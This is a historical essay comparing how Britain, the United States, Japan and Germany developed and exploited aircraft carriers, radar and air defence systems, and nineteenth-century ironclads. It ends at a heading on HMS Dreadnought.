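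The second problem was that Britain had built its carriers too early. It had built or begun its first four before anyone knew what a carrier needed for sustained operations. These ships limited the size of the navy's aircraft and air groups, and so the ways it could imagine using them. In van Tol's words, the navy was "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships", and the money it had already spent on them discouraged it from starting again. Van Tol's explanation, lack of money, is more convincing than the Washington Treaty of 1922, which Tsukamoto partly blames. The treaty limited the size of the main navies and let the United States and Japan each convert two very large unfinished warships into carriers. But it also classed existing carriers as experimental and let their owners replace them at any time, within a total tonnage that was the same for Britain as for the United States.

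The navy also saw carriers as support for battleships. British officers wanted carrier aircraft to find the enemy fleet, slow it with torpedoes and spot for the battleships that would sink it. Spotting meant watching where shells fell and reporting back, which aircraft had to do because battleship guns could fire further than their crews could see. The First World War had made this supporting role seem so obvious that hardly anyone questioned it. In 1941, after British carrier aircraft had crippled an Italian fleet in harbour, a book by Admiral Sir Reginald Bacon still described the aeroplane as an auxiliary.

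This view was not uniquely British. Geoffrey Till's 1996 chapter, *Adopting the aircraft carrier*, concludes that all three navies underestimated air power at sea and differed only in degree, the British doing so most and the Japanese least. Tsukamoto reports that Till gives the strategic situation more weight than any other cause. Britain had to plan against Germany, Italy and Japan at once, and German bombers had already reached London in the First World War. The United States and Japan could each concentrate on the other. The air force's control explains the poor aircraft and the shortage of naval airmen very well, but not the attachment to spotting, which the Americans shared at first. The Americans moved beyond it because they had ways of testing other ideas.

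### How the US Navy got more aircraft into the air

The American process began with war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. In the early 1920s, before the navy had a usable carrier, the college's president, Admiral William Sims, had officers fight imaginary carrier battles under rules based on real data about ships and aircraft. The games suggested that a battleship can keep firing but a carrier hits in pulses, because its aircraft deliver one heavy blow and then have to return, refuel and rearm. Having more aircraft in the air was therefore a great advantage, as was striking first, and the best first target was the enemy's carrier.

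The Bureau of Aeronautics, which Congress created in 1921, gave these ideas money and protection. Rear Admiral William Moffett ran it until his death in 1933. The bureau had its own budget, so improvements such as better engines and arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, did not have to compete with guns for money each year. It also sent technical data to Newport for the games. Moffett lobbied hard against a separate air force on the British model, which Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the army publicly demanded. Mitchell's campaign probably helped naval aviation anyway, because it forced the navy to show what its aircraft could do.

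Congress then required that aviators command carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations, which gave ambitious young officers a reason to fly. The navy had hardly any pilots senior enough for these posts, so it set up a shorter course that qualified older officers as aviation observers. One of them was Captain Joseph Reeves, a gunnery expert who had headed the tactics department at Newport. In October 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons, including those on *Langley*.

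Reeves found that *Langley* had never had more than six aircraft in the air at once. The British carrier *Eagle* had managed the same number in its trials in 1920, so at this point the Americans were no better at operating carriers than the British. Both navies kept the deck clear for landing. After each aircraft landed, the crew had to move it to the lift and take it below before the next could come in. Reeves told his pilots that they had "no conception of the capabilities and limitations of the air force" and set them to work on the problem. Naval Gazing's *Carrier Operations Part 3* (2025), from a naval history blog, describes the system they arrived at:

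1. A hook on the aircraft's tail catches one of several wires across the deck and stops it.
2. A deckhand frees the hook. Each member of the deck crew has one job, and the colour of his shirt shows which.
3. The crew lowers a wire barrier further up the deck, and the pilot taxis over it to a parking area at the bow.
4. The barrier goes up again. If the next aircraft misses the wires, it hits the barrier instead of the parked aircraft.

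The barrier usually damaged any aircraft it stopped, but it cut the time per landing from three and a half minutes to 90 seconds or less. Aircraft also no longer had to go below, so the size of the hangar no longer limited how many the ship could carry. By February 1926 *Langley* could keep 16 aircraft in the air, and a year later 22. In April 1928 it sailed for Hawaii with 42 aircraft on board, 36 of them on the flight deck.

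The landing rate mattered as much as parking space, because aircraft burn fuel while they wait to land. Naval Gazing's *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024) gives an example in which every aircraft has a 20-minute fuel reserve. A carrier that lands one every 30 seconds, as American ships later could, recovers 41. At the British rate in the mid-1920s, about one every five minutes, it recovers five. *Langley*'s pilots protested against the new system, which was more dangerous for them, but Reeves was their commander. A British captain usually knew little about flying, and his pilots could complain to the RAF.

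The navy then tested its carriers in annual exercises called fleet problems. In January 1929 *Saratoga* launched 83 aircraft, a record for one ship, in a mock attack on the Panama Canal. In exercises between *Lexington* and *Saratoga* over the next few years, the carrier that struck first repeatedly won. This led the navy to develop a scout that could also dive-bomb the carrier it found, an aircraft that no one else had.

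Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the Newport games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the fleet that won the Pacific war. But the games had weaknesses, and O'Neil (2003), in *Military Transformation as a Competitive Systemic Process*, lists poor data on some weapons, moves that each covered three minutes of battle, which was too coarse for some purposes, and scenarios that reflected what officers already expected. Van Tol found no record of 1930s games about how to use several carriers together. The games deserve much of the credit for the American emphasis on numbers and striking first, but they contributed much less to the massed carrier force, which Japan developed first.

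Battleship officers remained in charge too. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) says that the official reports on the Panama attack and on a similar mock attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932 emphasized the problems in carrying them out. This caution was reasonable for a time, because in the 1920s carrier aircraft could not lift a bomb big enough to sink a battleship, and torpedo planes had to fly low and slow into the ship's guns. According to O'Neil, the first American carrier bombers that could take a 1,000-pound bomb to a target 250 nautical miles away date from 1938.

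By the start of the war, the three navies carried very different numbers of aircraft on ships of similar size. The figures below are approximate.

| Carrier | Navy | Standard displacement (tons) | Aircraft | Main storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yorktown* class | United States | 20,000 | 72 | Flight deck |
| *Hiryu* | Japan | 17,000 | 60 | Hangar |
| *Ark Royal* | Britain | 22,000 | 50–60 | Hangar |
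| *Illustrious* | Britain | 23,000 | 36 | Armoured hangar |

Wildenberg gives an average of 72 aircraft for American carriers and 63 for Japanese ones, while Cox (2017), in *Carrier Versus Carrier (Us Versus Them)*, gives 60–70 and 50–60. On either count, the Americans had about ten more per ship. *Ark Royal* carried nearly as many aircraft as the Japanese ships, which also kept theirs in the hangar. British air groups became very small with the next class, when the navy chose to put armour around the hangar.

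### Japan masses its carriers

The Japanese navy also kept control of its own aircraft. The army twice suggested a single air force, but the navy's aviation was larger and better than the army's, and no civilian minister had the power to impose a merger. The navy set up an aviation department in 1927 and a carrier division in 1928, which trained regularly with the battleships. Japan also had a geographic reason to invest in carriers, which *Passing the Baton* describes as a practical and economical way to defend a long chain of islands, many without airfields.

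Japan's innovation was to use many carriers as one force. In the war with China from 1937, naval airmen learned that they needed large numbers of aircraft to win control of the air, so their carriers operated together off the Chinese coast. War games also supported grouping carriers. The US Navy preferred to keep its carriers apart because an enemy who found one carrier in a group would find them all. Japan accepted that risk and in April 1941 grouped its carriers into the First Air Fleet, which had six large carriers by the time it attacked Pearl Harbor.

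Japanese carrier crews became extremely good at combined attacks. At Midway in June 1942, four Japanese carriers launched 108 aircraft in seven minutes, and the aircraft were on their way in one formation within 15 minutes of the start. According to Cox, two American carriers needed nearly an hour to launch about 90 aircraft, which then set off in separate groups.

Britain had meanwhile carried out a small version of Beatty's plan. On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 Swordfish from *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto and disabled three of its six battleships, losing two aircraft. The following March, carrier aircraft damaged an Italian battleship and stopped a cruiser off Cape Matapan in Greece, which let British battleships catch and sink three cruisers that night. Tritten says the victory affected the whole course of the Mediterranean war. These attacks give Britain some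 claim to be the first exploiter too. But Taranto was a raid from one ship, two of the three battleships later returned to service, and the British still used carriers mainly to support a fleet of battleships.

Japan used carriers on a larger scale. On 7 December 1941 about 350 aircraft from six carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in two waves and sank or damaged all eight American battleships there. Japanese officers had studied Taranto, and Wildenberg gives the Royal Navy some credit for setting an example. Over the next four months the carriers helped Japan conquer south-east Asia and then raided the Indian Ocean. In April 1942 their aircraft sank *Hermes*, one of the ships whose plans the Sempill Mission had brought to Japan.

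### Midway and the American recovery

The American carriers had been at sea during the attack on Pearl Harbor. With its battleships sunk or damaged, the US Navy had to rely on them, and six months later they destroyed much of the Japanese carrier force at Midway. Japan brought only four of its six large carriers. One of the other two, *Zuikaku*, was undamaged after the Battle of the Coral Sea in May but had too few aircraft and crews left, and the Japanese had no quick way of moving air groups between ships. The Americans did, and used squadrons from *Saratoga* to fill the gaps on *Yorktown*. On 4 June American dive-bombers set three Japanese carriers on fire within a few minutes and hit the fourth that afternoon. The Americans lost *Yorktown*.

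Wildenberg attributes the result at Midway to better American doctrine once the fleets met. American airmen prioritized finding the enemy's carriers, while the Japanese left most scouting to a few floatplanes from other ships. Parking aircraft on deck also gave each American carrier room for a second dive-bomber squadron. The extra squadron on *Enterprise* made up for *Hornet*'s dive-bombers, which never found the enemy, and allowed the Americans to hit three carriers at once.

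The argument about numbers is strong, but American codebreakers had warned Admiral Chester Nimitz that the Japanese were coming to Midway. Without that warning, his carriers might not have been there. The American attacks were also badly coordinated. The torpedo squadrons arrived without enough fighter cover and lost nearly all their aircraft, and the dive-bombers from two carriers reached the target together largely by luck.

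Japan had developed carrier attack but neglected defence, and its massed formation made the defeat worse. O'Neil points out that the Japanese had no radar to warn them, weak anti-aircraft guns and no good system for directing their fighters, so one attack could catch three ships at once. They had also fuelled and armed aircraft inside closed hangars, where the blast from an explosion could not escape, and had trained only a few specialists to fight fires.

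Japan then could not replace its losses. During the war the United States commissioned 17 large carriers of the *Essex* class, nine light carriers and more than a hundred small escort carriers. Cox counts only one new large Japanese carrier that reached a battle, and an American submarine sank it there. Japan also trained too few pilots to replace the experienced ones who died, and never produced enough reliable engines for fighters that could match the newest American models.

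Peacetime defence spending had hidden this weakness. O'Neil estimates that the American economy was about seven times the size of Japan's, yet for most of the interwar period the two countries put roughly equal resources into defence. In Horowitz's terms, Japan had enough money and organisational capital to adopt carrier warfare, and did so with great skill. Sustaining it through a long war against a much richer country took far more money.

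American methods also improved greatly. In the battles around Guadalcanal in late 1942, the carriers operated singly or in loose pairs, with unreliable radio and fighter direction, and the navy lost *Wasp* and *Hornet*. In March 1943 Admiral Ernest King's staff circulated an analysis of what had gone wrong. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman and others pressed for tight groups of several carriers, and a common Pacific Fleet doctrine that summer let ships join a group without special training. By early 1944 Task Force 58, the main American carrier force, could send repeated waves of aircraft against the same target while its own fighters and guns protected the ships.

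Van Tol also judges that it took the US Navy until 1944 to achieve the mature idea of carriers as an independent force that could strike ships and land targets. The Americans had needed almost three years to match the Japanese force of April 1941, though the American force was much larger and far better at defending itself. Two decades of preparation, including games, exercises and deck parks, had given the US Navy a good start, but it learned most of the rest by fighting Japan.

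### In defence of the British carriers

The Royal Navy had sensible reasons for giving *Illustrious* an armoured hangar. It expected to fight in the Mediterranean and the North Sea, within easy reach of land-based bombers, and when it designed the ship it had no radar to warn its fighters in time to take off. It planned to put the aircraft away during an attack, rely on anti-aircraft guns and protect the hangar with thick armour, including three inches of steel on the flight deck. In January 1941 German dive-bombers hit *Illustrious* with at least six bombs, but it still reached Malta. Off Okinawa in 1945, British carriers returned to action within hours of kamikaze hits that could put an American carrier out of the battle.

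Naval Gazing doubts parts of this defence. The Royal Navy saw Japan as its main enemy even in the mid-1930s, so European waters can't be the whole explanation for the armour. Another reason was that the RAF would supply so few naval aircraft that the navy had to protect the ones it had. Off Okinawa, the much larger American carrier force took about the same number of kamikaze hits as the small British one, which suggests that a big group of fighters protected a carrier better than armour did. Radar made this possible by giving the fighters enough warning. The British design suited the conditions of about 1936 quite well, but those conditions changed while the ships were being built.

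The British fleet in the Pacific eventually copied the Americans. It parked aircraft on deck, which allowed *Illustrious* to carry more than 50, and Tritten says the fleet took about a year to get used to American doctrine. British designers remained inventive, and their angled flight deck later became standard on carriers for jets. But although the Royal Navy had built *Argus*, its Pacific fleet fought near Okinawa in 1945 as a single task force of the US fleet, and most of its carrier aircraft were American.

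## Radar: many inventors and the British air defence system

Between the wars, Britain lost its lead in tanks and carriers but built the world's best air defence system around radar, which finds distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them. Ruecking (2018), in *An Assessment of British Transformation in the Interwar Years*, rates the modernisation of the British services as poor overall, with air defence as the exception. Several countries developed radar in the 1930s, and in 1939 Germany's sets were better than nearly all of Britain's.

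### How radar works

A radar transmitter sends out a very short pulse of radio waves, and a receiver picks up any echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second. If an echo comes back after a thousandth of a second, the pulse has covered 300 kilometres there and back, so the target is 150 kilometres (about 93 miles) away. The transmitter has to pause between pulses because a continuous signal would drown out the faint echo and give the receiver no distinct pulse to time.

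Radar uses the antenna to find a target's direction. If the antenna sends out waves in a narrow beam, the target must lie where the beam was pointing when the echo came back. The width of the beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an antenna one metre wide produces a beam of about six degrees. At 13 metres, the wavelength of the main British stations, an equally narrow beam would need an antenna about 130 metres wide.

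Short waves give a sharper picture than long waves from an antenna small enough to fit on an aircraft. They also detect low-flying aircraft better, because long waves reflect off the sea and largely cancel themselves out near the surface. But in the 1930s nobody could generate short waves with enough power to produce a useful echo at long range.

### Who built it first

In 1904 a German, Christian Hülsmeyer, demonstrated a device that detected ships by their radio echoes. He hoped it would prevent collisions. Shipping companies were impressed but did not buy it, since their ships could already contact each other by wireless. The device also could not measure a ship's distance.

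Between 1934 and 1939, eight countries independently and secretly developed pulsed radar. *History of radar* lists them as Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, the Netherlands, France and Italy. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's study *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) dates some of the early tests. Robert Page of the US Naval Research Laboratory detected an aircraft a mile away with a pulsed set in late 1934. The German firm GEMA, working for the navy, was using pulses by 1935 and detected an aircraft at 17 miles in February 1936.

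The British started later but moved faster. In January 1935 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for new ways of stopping bombers. The committee asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio engineer, whether a "death ray" was possible. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it was not, but remembered a report by Post Office engineers that passing aircraft disturbed their radio signals. On 26 February the two men showed that they could detect an aircraft by its effect on radio signals, and by July their team was using radio pulses to detect aircraft 40 miles away.

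If any detection by radio echo counts as radar, Germany invented it in 1904. If a working radar has to measure range, the United States has the best claim, by a few months. Britain was probably the first to reach a range that could give useful warning of an air raid. These dates are so close together that it makes more sense to call radar a simultaneous invention, which complicates any count of inventors and exploiters.

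### Better sets in Germany

The German and British radar sets of 1939 differed greatly. The ranges below are typical, but actual ranges varied with the target's height and size.

| Set | Country | Wavelength | Range | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home | Britain | 13 m | 80 miles (aircraft) | Five stations by autumn 1938 |
| Chain Home Low | Britain | 1.5 m | 30 miles (low-flying aircraft) | December 1939 |
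| Freya | Germany | 2.4 m | 60 miles (aircraft) | A few sets by 1939 |
| Seetakt | Germany | About 80 cm | 9–12 miles (large ships) | On the warship *Graf Spee* by August 1939 |

German sets were more rugged than British ones and gave finer detail. Britain had nothing at sea to match the German naval radar Seetakt, which improved *Graf Spee*'s gunnery against three British cruisers in December 1939. Britain's Chain Home was close to obsolete when it entered service. It sent radio waves out over the sea like a floodlight, and its operators worked out direction by comparing the echoes received by different antennas.

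Watson-Watt had chosen this crude design deliberately. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) describes his "cult of the imperfect", which meant using existing parts where possible and quickly delivering something good enough. The first five stations, which protected the approaches to London, were to cost £60,000. By September 1939 Britain had about 20 stations from the Channel to Scotland and had placed radar contracts worth £10 million.

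### From an echo to an interception

As the RAF's head of supply and research, Air Marshal Hugh Dowding had funded the first radar research, and in 1936 he took charge of the new Fighter Command. He and Tizard realised that a warning was useless unless it reached the fighters in time. From 1936 RAF officers and scientists spent two years at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, working out how to guide fighters to bombers from the ground. When calculating machines proved too slow, Tizard suggested a short cut that pilots called the "Tizzy Angle". The controller pictured a line between the fighters and the bombers as the base of a triangle, then sent the fighters off at the same angle to that line as the bombers, so that both would meet at the top.

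The British air defence system built partly on an organisation from the First World War, when Edward Ashmore, an army officer, defended London with a network of observers. They telephoned sightings to a central room, where staff tracked raids with counters on a large map. Radar added the early warning that this older system lacked.

Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*, an official despatch that he wrote in 1941, explains how the system worked by the summer of 1940:

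1. Chain Home stations, about 30 miles apart, detected aircraft over the sea. They failed completely below 1,000 feet, so Chain Home Low stations covered the gap.
2. The stations telephoned their plots to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Different stations often put the same formation in different places. The staff combined their reports into a single track and decided whether the aircraft were British, with help from liaison officers who knew where British bombers and patrols were flying. During 1940 a device that changed the echo from British aircraft made this easier.
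3. The filter room passed each track by telephone to the command's own operations room and to the groups and sectors concerned, all at the same time. A group covered a large region, such as south-east England, and each group had several sectors. Every operations room had a map table, where staff removed counters after 15 minutes so that old positions did not confuse anyone.
4. Chain Home faced out to sea, so once the raiders crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear. Their reports went through separate centres to the sectors and groups.
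5. The group commander decided which sector should meet a raid and how many fighters to send.
6. The sector commander chose the squadrons and guided them by radio. Selected fighters transmitted a signal for 15 seconds of every minute, which let ground stations work out where they were. "Vector 230" told a pilot to fly on a course of 230 degrees.

Dowding kept identification at the centre but thought it impossible to run the fighting from there, so each level received only what it needed. The radio code had to be simple enough to memorise, and the Germans sometimes understood it. "Angels" gave the height in thousands of feet, but Dowding added a secret correction that made "Angels 18" mean 21,000 feet. German fighters that arrived to dive on a British patrol then sometimes found it above them.

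Speed mattered as much as accuracy. Bombers from the Calais area could reach London in less than half an hour, and a British fighter needed at least ten minutes to climb to 20,000 feet. Information from a radar station could reach the sectors in as little as four minutes, during which a bomber at 190 miles an hour would cover about 13 miles.

### How much difference it made in 1940

In the RAF's 1934 air defence exercise, before radar, fighters intercepted only two attackers in five, according to Cortes. By the end of 1936 the Biggin Hill teams were intercepting more than 90 per cent of daylight raids if the bombers kept to a known height, but only about 60 per cent if they changed it.

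Popular histories often give figures of 75 to 90 per cent or more for the Battle of Britain itself, the German attempt from July to October 1940 to win control of the air before an invasion. These figures seem to come from the Air Ministry's *The Battle of Britain*, a wartime account for the public. Dowding admired the account overall but objected to its claim that his squadrons were stronger at the end of the battle than at the beginning, which he thought encouraged complacency.

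The figure from the RAF's own records is much lower. When Fighter Command's research branch analysed them in 1952, it found that only 31 per cent of sorties (flights by a single aircraft) sent up to intercept raids between 8 August and 30 September 1940 had engaged the enemy. The share rose to nearly 40 per cent in late September. Both figures could be right, because a raid counts as intercepted if one squadron finds it, even when two others miss it. But the lower one better reflects how efficiently the system used its fighters, and it suggests that most flights still found nothing. Neither can be compared directly with the results of the 1934 exercise, which counted attackers.

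Better evidence comes from the German switch to night bombing. Chain Home still gave warning in the dark, but controllers could not guide a fighter close enough for its pilot to see a bomber. During a raid on Birmingham in November 1940, the RAF had 100 aircraft in the air, and the only German loss was an accident. The RAF then added ground radars that could guide a single fighter inland, and better radar in the fighters. In January 1941 it had flown 198 night sorties for each German aircraft it shot down. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says the new equipment and methods cut this to 47. More practised crews must have helped too, but a fourfold improvement in a few months is hard to explain without the new ability to guide fighters to within sight of a bomber.

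American radar detected the attack on Pearl Harbor, but the warning was not acted on. An army set in Hawaii picked up the Japanese aircraft nearly 150 miles out, and its operators reported them. The information centre had only two people on duty and no way of telling friend from foe. The senior officer there, on his second watch, assumed the aircraft were American bombers and did not alert the fighters.

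Dowding wrote that nothing but radar could have provided the warnings Britain received in 1940. Without them he would have had to keep patrols in the air all day, which his command could not have sustained for long. But other things also helped Britain win. German single-engined fighters could not escort bombers beyond London, so British squadrons could rest in the north. British pilots who parachuted to safety could fight again. Germany also called off its attacks on the radar stations early, and in September moved its main effort from the RAF's airfields to London. Cortes puts the losses at almost 2,000 German aircraft and about 1,500 British, a fairly narrow margin, and Dowding called the situation critical.

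Still, Britain clearly meets the test for an exploiter. It used radar on a national scale, with an organisation no other country had, and its fighters held out until the season for an invasion had passed.

### Why Germany built no equivalent

The German navy kept its excellent air-warning radar secret from the Luftwaffe, the German air force. Its commander, Hermann Göring, found out at a demonstration in July 1938 and was furious. The navy told him that the Luftwaffe could invent its own. The Luftwaffe ordered the sets anyway and called them Freya, but the navy kept trying to stop it from buying from GEMA, the manufacturer.

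The Luftwaffe then treated radar as a way to use fewer ground observers. It connected Freya to the observers' existing telephone network, which was too slow and had too little capacity. Each air district defended its own targets, and no filter room combined their reports. On the second day of the war, German radar detected British bombers heading for Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters were only just taking off when the bombers turned for home. In December 1939 the defenders reacted in time and shot down more than half of a force of 24 bombers, so the network could work against a small daylight raid. Later in the war, when observers reported hearing aircraft overhead, controllers sometimes sent up more fighters to attack what were actually other German fighters.

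Rivalry between services can't be the whole explanation, because Britain had plenty of it. The Royal Navy insisted on its own radar laboratory. The War Office did not want scientists to suggest projects or work closely with serving officers. Nobody had worked out how to pass readings from the army's gun-laying radars to its guns, so crews had to improvise links during the first month of the Battle of Britain. Britain used radar best in Fighter Command, where scientists and officers worked on the same problem and a powerful commander wanted it solved.

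Britain faced a specific and frightening problem. By the mid-1930s Germany was building a large bomber force. According to an official report in 1934, fighters needed 16 minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour, which meant detecting it about 70 miles from the coast. That gave Watson-Watt a target and made it easier to reject distractions. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, joined Tizard's committee and pressed so hard for infrared detection and aerial mines that other members resigned, and the Air Ministry rebuilt the committee without him.

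Germany planned to win by attacking, and British bombing did little damage to its cities until 1942, so it had less reason than Britain to assign scarce engineers to defending them. Britain was a status quo power, worried about losing its position. Radar also suited the RAF as an organisation because it helped fighter squadrons do the job they already had. By Horowitz's reasoning, it should therefore have been much easier to adopt than the carrier.

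Germany improved its defences once it needed them. From early 1941 it used its very accurate Würzburg radar to guide night fighters. In February 1944 it put air warning, guns and fighters under one central headquarters. Britain had opened its filter room in October 1938, so Germany took more than five years to match Britain's central organisation.

### The magnetron and the Tizard Mission

Short-wave radar still lacked a powerful enough source of radio waves. In early 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, built a cavity magnetron that could produce strong pulses at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres. The device is a block of copper with several hollows around a central space. A magnetic field makes electrons curl past the openings of the hollows, and the moving electrons set up radio waves inside them, much as blowing across a bottle produces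 a note. The size of the hollows largely determines the wavelength.

In September 1940 Tizard led a mission to the United States that took the magnetron as part of an exchange of technical secrets. American engineers were working on centimetre waves too but could not get enough power from their valves. According to *Radar in World War II*, the British device was 100 times more powerful than anything they had seen. Bell Laboratories quickly put it into production. On the mission's advice, the Americans set up a central laboratory staffed mostly by civilian scientists, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The laboratory produced 150 radar systems during the war, including sets for night fighters, anti-aircraft guns and aircraft hunting submarines.

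The transfer took only weeks because Britain wanted it to succeed. The Americans took longer to learn to use the equipment. Between August and November 1942 the US Navy suffered significant losses in five night battles near Guadalcanal, although it had more and better radar than the Japanese. It concluded that ships needed a single room to bring together reports from radar, lookouts and radio, a smaller version of Dowding's solution. It formally adopted this room, called the combat information centre, in January 1943. In October 1944 American ships used radar and these centres to destroy a Japanese force at night in the Surigao Strait in the Philippines.

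Britain and the United States therefore both exploited the later, more compact radars. After the RAF introduced an improved airborne radar, which still used longer waves, German submarines in the Atlantic sank about ten ships for each submarine lost. By the spring of 1943 they were sinking fewer than one. Codebreaking, searchlights on aircraft and better search methods also contributed to this change, and radar's part would be hard to separate from theirs.

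### Germany captures a magnetron, and Japan neglects one

German researchers had explored centimetre waves before almost anyone else. But they lacked a powerful enough source and enough engineers, and in January 1939 the authorities told them to concentrate on longer waves. On 2 February 1943 a British bomber carrying H2S, a magnetron radar that showed the ground through cloud, crashed near Rotterdam on only the second mission with the new set. The Germans wrote a report on the wreckage within weeks and had a prototype copy ready for testing in six months.

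The Germans also found a faster way to benefit from H2S. By the end of 1943 their night fighters carried a receiver that homed in on its signals, so British bombers using H2S gave away their positions. The Luftwaffe had its best months of night fighting that winter. By late 1944 German radar had largely caught up, but Germany no longer had enough aircraft to carry the advanced sets.

The British had also worried that using Window, strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes, would teach Germany to do the same. They had developed it by late 1941 but held it back, partly because the Germans could easily drop foil over Britain. They first used it over Hamburg on 24 July 1943, after they had radars that could cope with it. Germany had its own version and had forbidden research on it for fear that the British would copy it. Both sides expected the other to copy it so quickly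 that using it first might not be worth it.

Japan fell behind in radar even though its engineers had built a cavity magnetron for the navy by 1939, about a year before the one in Birmingham. Japan therefore has a good claim to have invented the device. That year a Japanese set with a 10-centimetre wavelength detected ships in Tokyo Bay at up to five kilometres. But the navy did not pursue radar vigorously, because it worried that the signals would give away its ships and it trusted its superb optical equipment and its training for night battles.

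Japanese naval leaders changed their minds about radar after the Battle of Cape Matapan, where it let the British surprise Italian cruisers at night. They ordered a crash programme in August 1941, not knowing that codebreakers had also helped the British. By then Japan had too few specialists, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of what a full American programme needed, and its army and navy kept their radar work separate. The Office of the Secretary of Defense puts Japanese radar at the end of the war at about the British level of 1940.

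Japan had also overlooked one of its own inventions. In 1926 the engineer Yagi Hidetsugu developed a simple directional antenna, and the British and Americans later used it in airborne radars. The Japanese military did not learn how useful the antenna was for radar until 1942, from British equipment captured in Singapore.

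## Ironclads and the Dreadnought: a leading navy that followed and then led

The nineteenth-century Royal Navy is evidence against the view that dominant powers miss new weapons. From 1817 Britain tried to keep a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined, usually those of France and Russia. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) describes France as the usual innovator in this period and Britain as the "quick follower", yet Britain stayed ahead. It also kept its lead after 1906, when it built HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made Britain's existing fleet out of date.

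### Shells, propellers and armour

In 1822 a French artillery officer, Henri-Joseph Paixhans, argued that large guns firing explosive shells would let small ships destroy the biggest wooden battleships. Armies had used shells for centuries, but navies feared that shells would blow up or set fire to the ships carrying them. Paixhans wanted steamers with a few shell guns each and crews of 30 to 50. France would then need far fewer experienced sailors, of whom Britain had many more. He expected the British to copy the guns, so he also wanted iron armour. The French navy began testing his gun in 1824 and introduced it throughout the fleet in 1837, but it kept its battleships.

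Early steamers had paddle wheels, which took up much of the side where a battleship carried its guns. One good shot could also wreck them. A screw propeller works under water and leaves the sides free. In 1846 Britain put engines and propellers into two existing battleships. France then built *Napoléon*, the first battleship designed for steam from the start, launched in 1850 and finished in 1852. Britain hurried to complete its own, *Agamemnon*. At the end of 1858 each navy had 29 steam battleships ready, but Britain had 21 more under way and France only 11. By 1860 Britain led by 58 to 49, according to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*.

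Armour took longer because tests in the 1840s had convinced both navies that iron plates stopped shot no better than oak and produced worse splinters. The Crimean War changed French minds. Russian shells destroyed a Turkish squadron at Sinope in 1853, and in 1855 French floating batteries with iron plates bombarded a Russian fort at Kinburn, on the Black Sea. In 1858 the British military attaché in Paris, Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, reported that in French trials against new plates, most of the shot fired from 20 metres broke up. He had also seen a large armoured steamer under construction at Toulon.

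France launched *Gloire*, the first sea-going ironclad, on 24 November 1859 and put it into service in August 1860. It had a wooden hull behind about 12 centimetres of iron. Britain responded with HMS *Warrior*, which it launched on 29 December 1860 and completed in October 1861, 14 months after *Gloire* entered service. *Warrior* had an iron hull and was much larger, at about 9,100 tons to *Gloire*'s 5,600. Wooden hulls could carry less weight and tended to rot behind the armour, but France had too little industrial capacity to build a whole fleet of iron ones.

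### Why Britain let France go first

Lambert argues in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that Britain deliberately let France take the lead. British designers had a plan for a wooden-hulled ironclad ready by March 1858, the month France ordered *Gloire*, but the Admiralty did not want to start a race, since the navy with the most ships loses the most when a new type makes the old ones less useful. By waiting, Britain could let France pay to find out what worked, then use its own much bigger shipbuilding industry to build more and better ships.

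While it waited, Britain protected itself by continuing to build wooden steam battleships into 1860, ordering a few ironclads and starting to fortify its dockyards, which armoured ships could now attack at close range. It also had excellent intelligence, including detailed drawings of new French ships. The French hardly tried to hide these ships, because Napoleon III wanted them to put pressure on Britain to support his plans for redrawing the map of Europe.

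In November 1860 France ordered ten more ironclads. When the British naval attaché confirmed this in February 1861, the admirals on the Admiralty's board warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, waited until May to begin converting five half-built wooden battleships into ironclads. The first, *Royal Oak*, was ready in May 1863. France did not finish the first of its ten until February 1865. Britain had meanwhile ordered three enormous iron ships, and France completed nothing of that size for another decade.

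Lambert's completion dates give the following totals for large sea-going ironclads, leaving out coastal ships and floating batteries.

| End of year | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1 | 0 |
| 1862 | 6 | 4 |
| 1864 | 6 | 8 |
| 1865 | 11 | 9 |
| 1866 | 12 | 14 |
| 1868 | 16 | 22 |

Lambert says that Britain had recovered undisputed superiority by 1864. These numbers do not quite show that, since France moved ahead again in 1865, but his argument also depends on quality. British armour plate was at least 25 per cent stronger than French plate. By the end of 1863 it was clear that French guns could do little against armour, while a new British gun could pierce any French ship. The French government had also lost interest in the race by then. The race cost Britain surprisingly little. New ironclads took about £1 million a year from a naval budget of about £11 million, and replaced wooden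 ships that would have cost at least £600,000.

Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, is less impressed. *Warrior*'s armour covered only the middle of the ship and left the steering gear exposed. The Admiralty had designed it to sail anywhere in the world, although the French threat was in the Channel. Even the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". Fuller thinks the board's alarm in 1861 was genuine. *Warrior* was also many months late, so some of what looks like patience was probably delay and indecision.

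Waiting was also a gamble. For 14 months France had the only sea-going ironclad in the world, and at the end of 1862 it still had more ironclads than Britain. Lambert replies that Napoleon wanted influence, not war, and that Britain still had its wooden fleet. This seems right, but it means waiting was safe partly because of what the rival wanted. In 1940 France faced a rival that did want war. Because Britain and France never fought, neither counts as the exploiter of the ironclad. Britain did gain the freedom to disagree with Napoleon over Italy and Poland without worrying about its dockyards.

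### HMS *Dreadnought*

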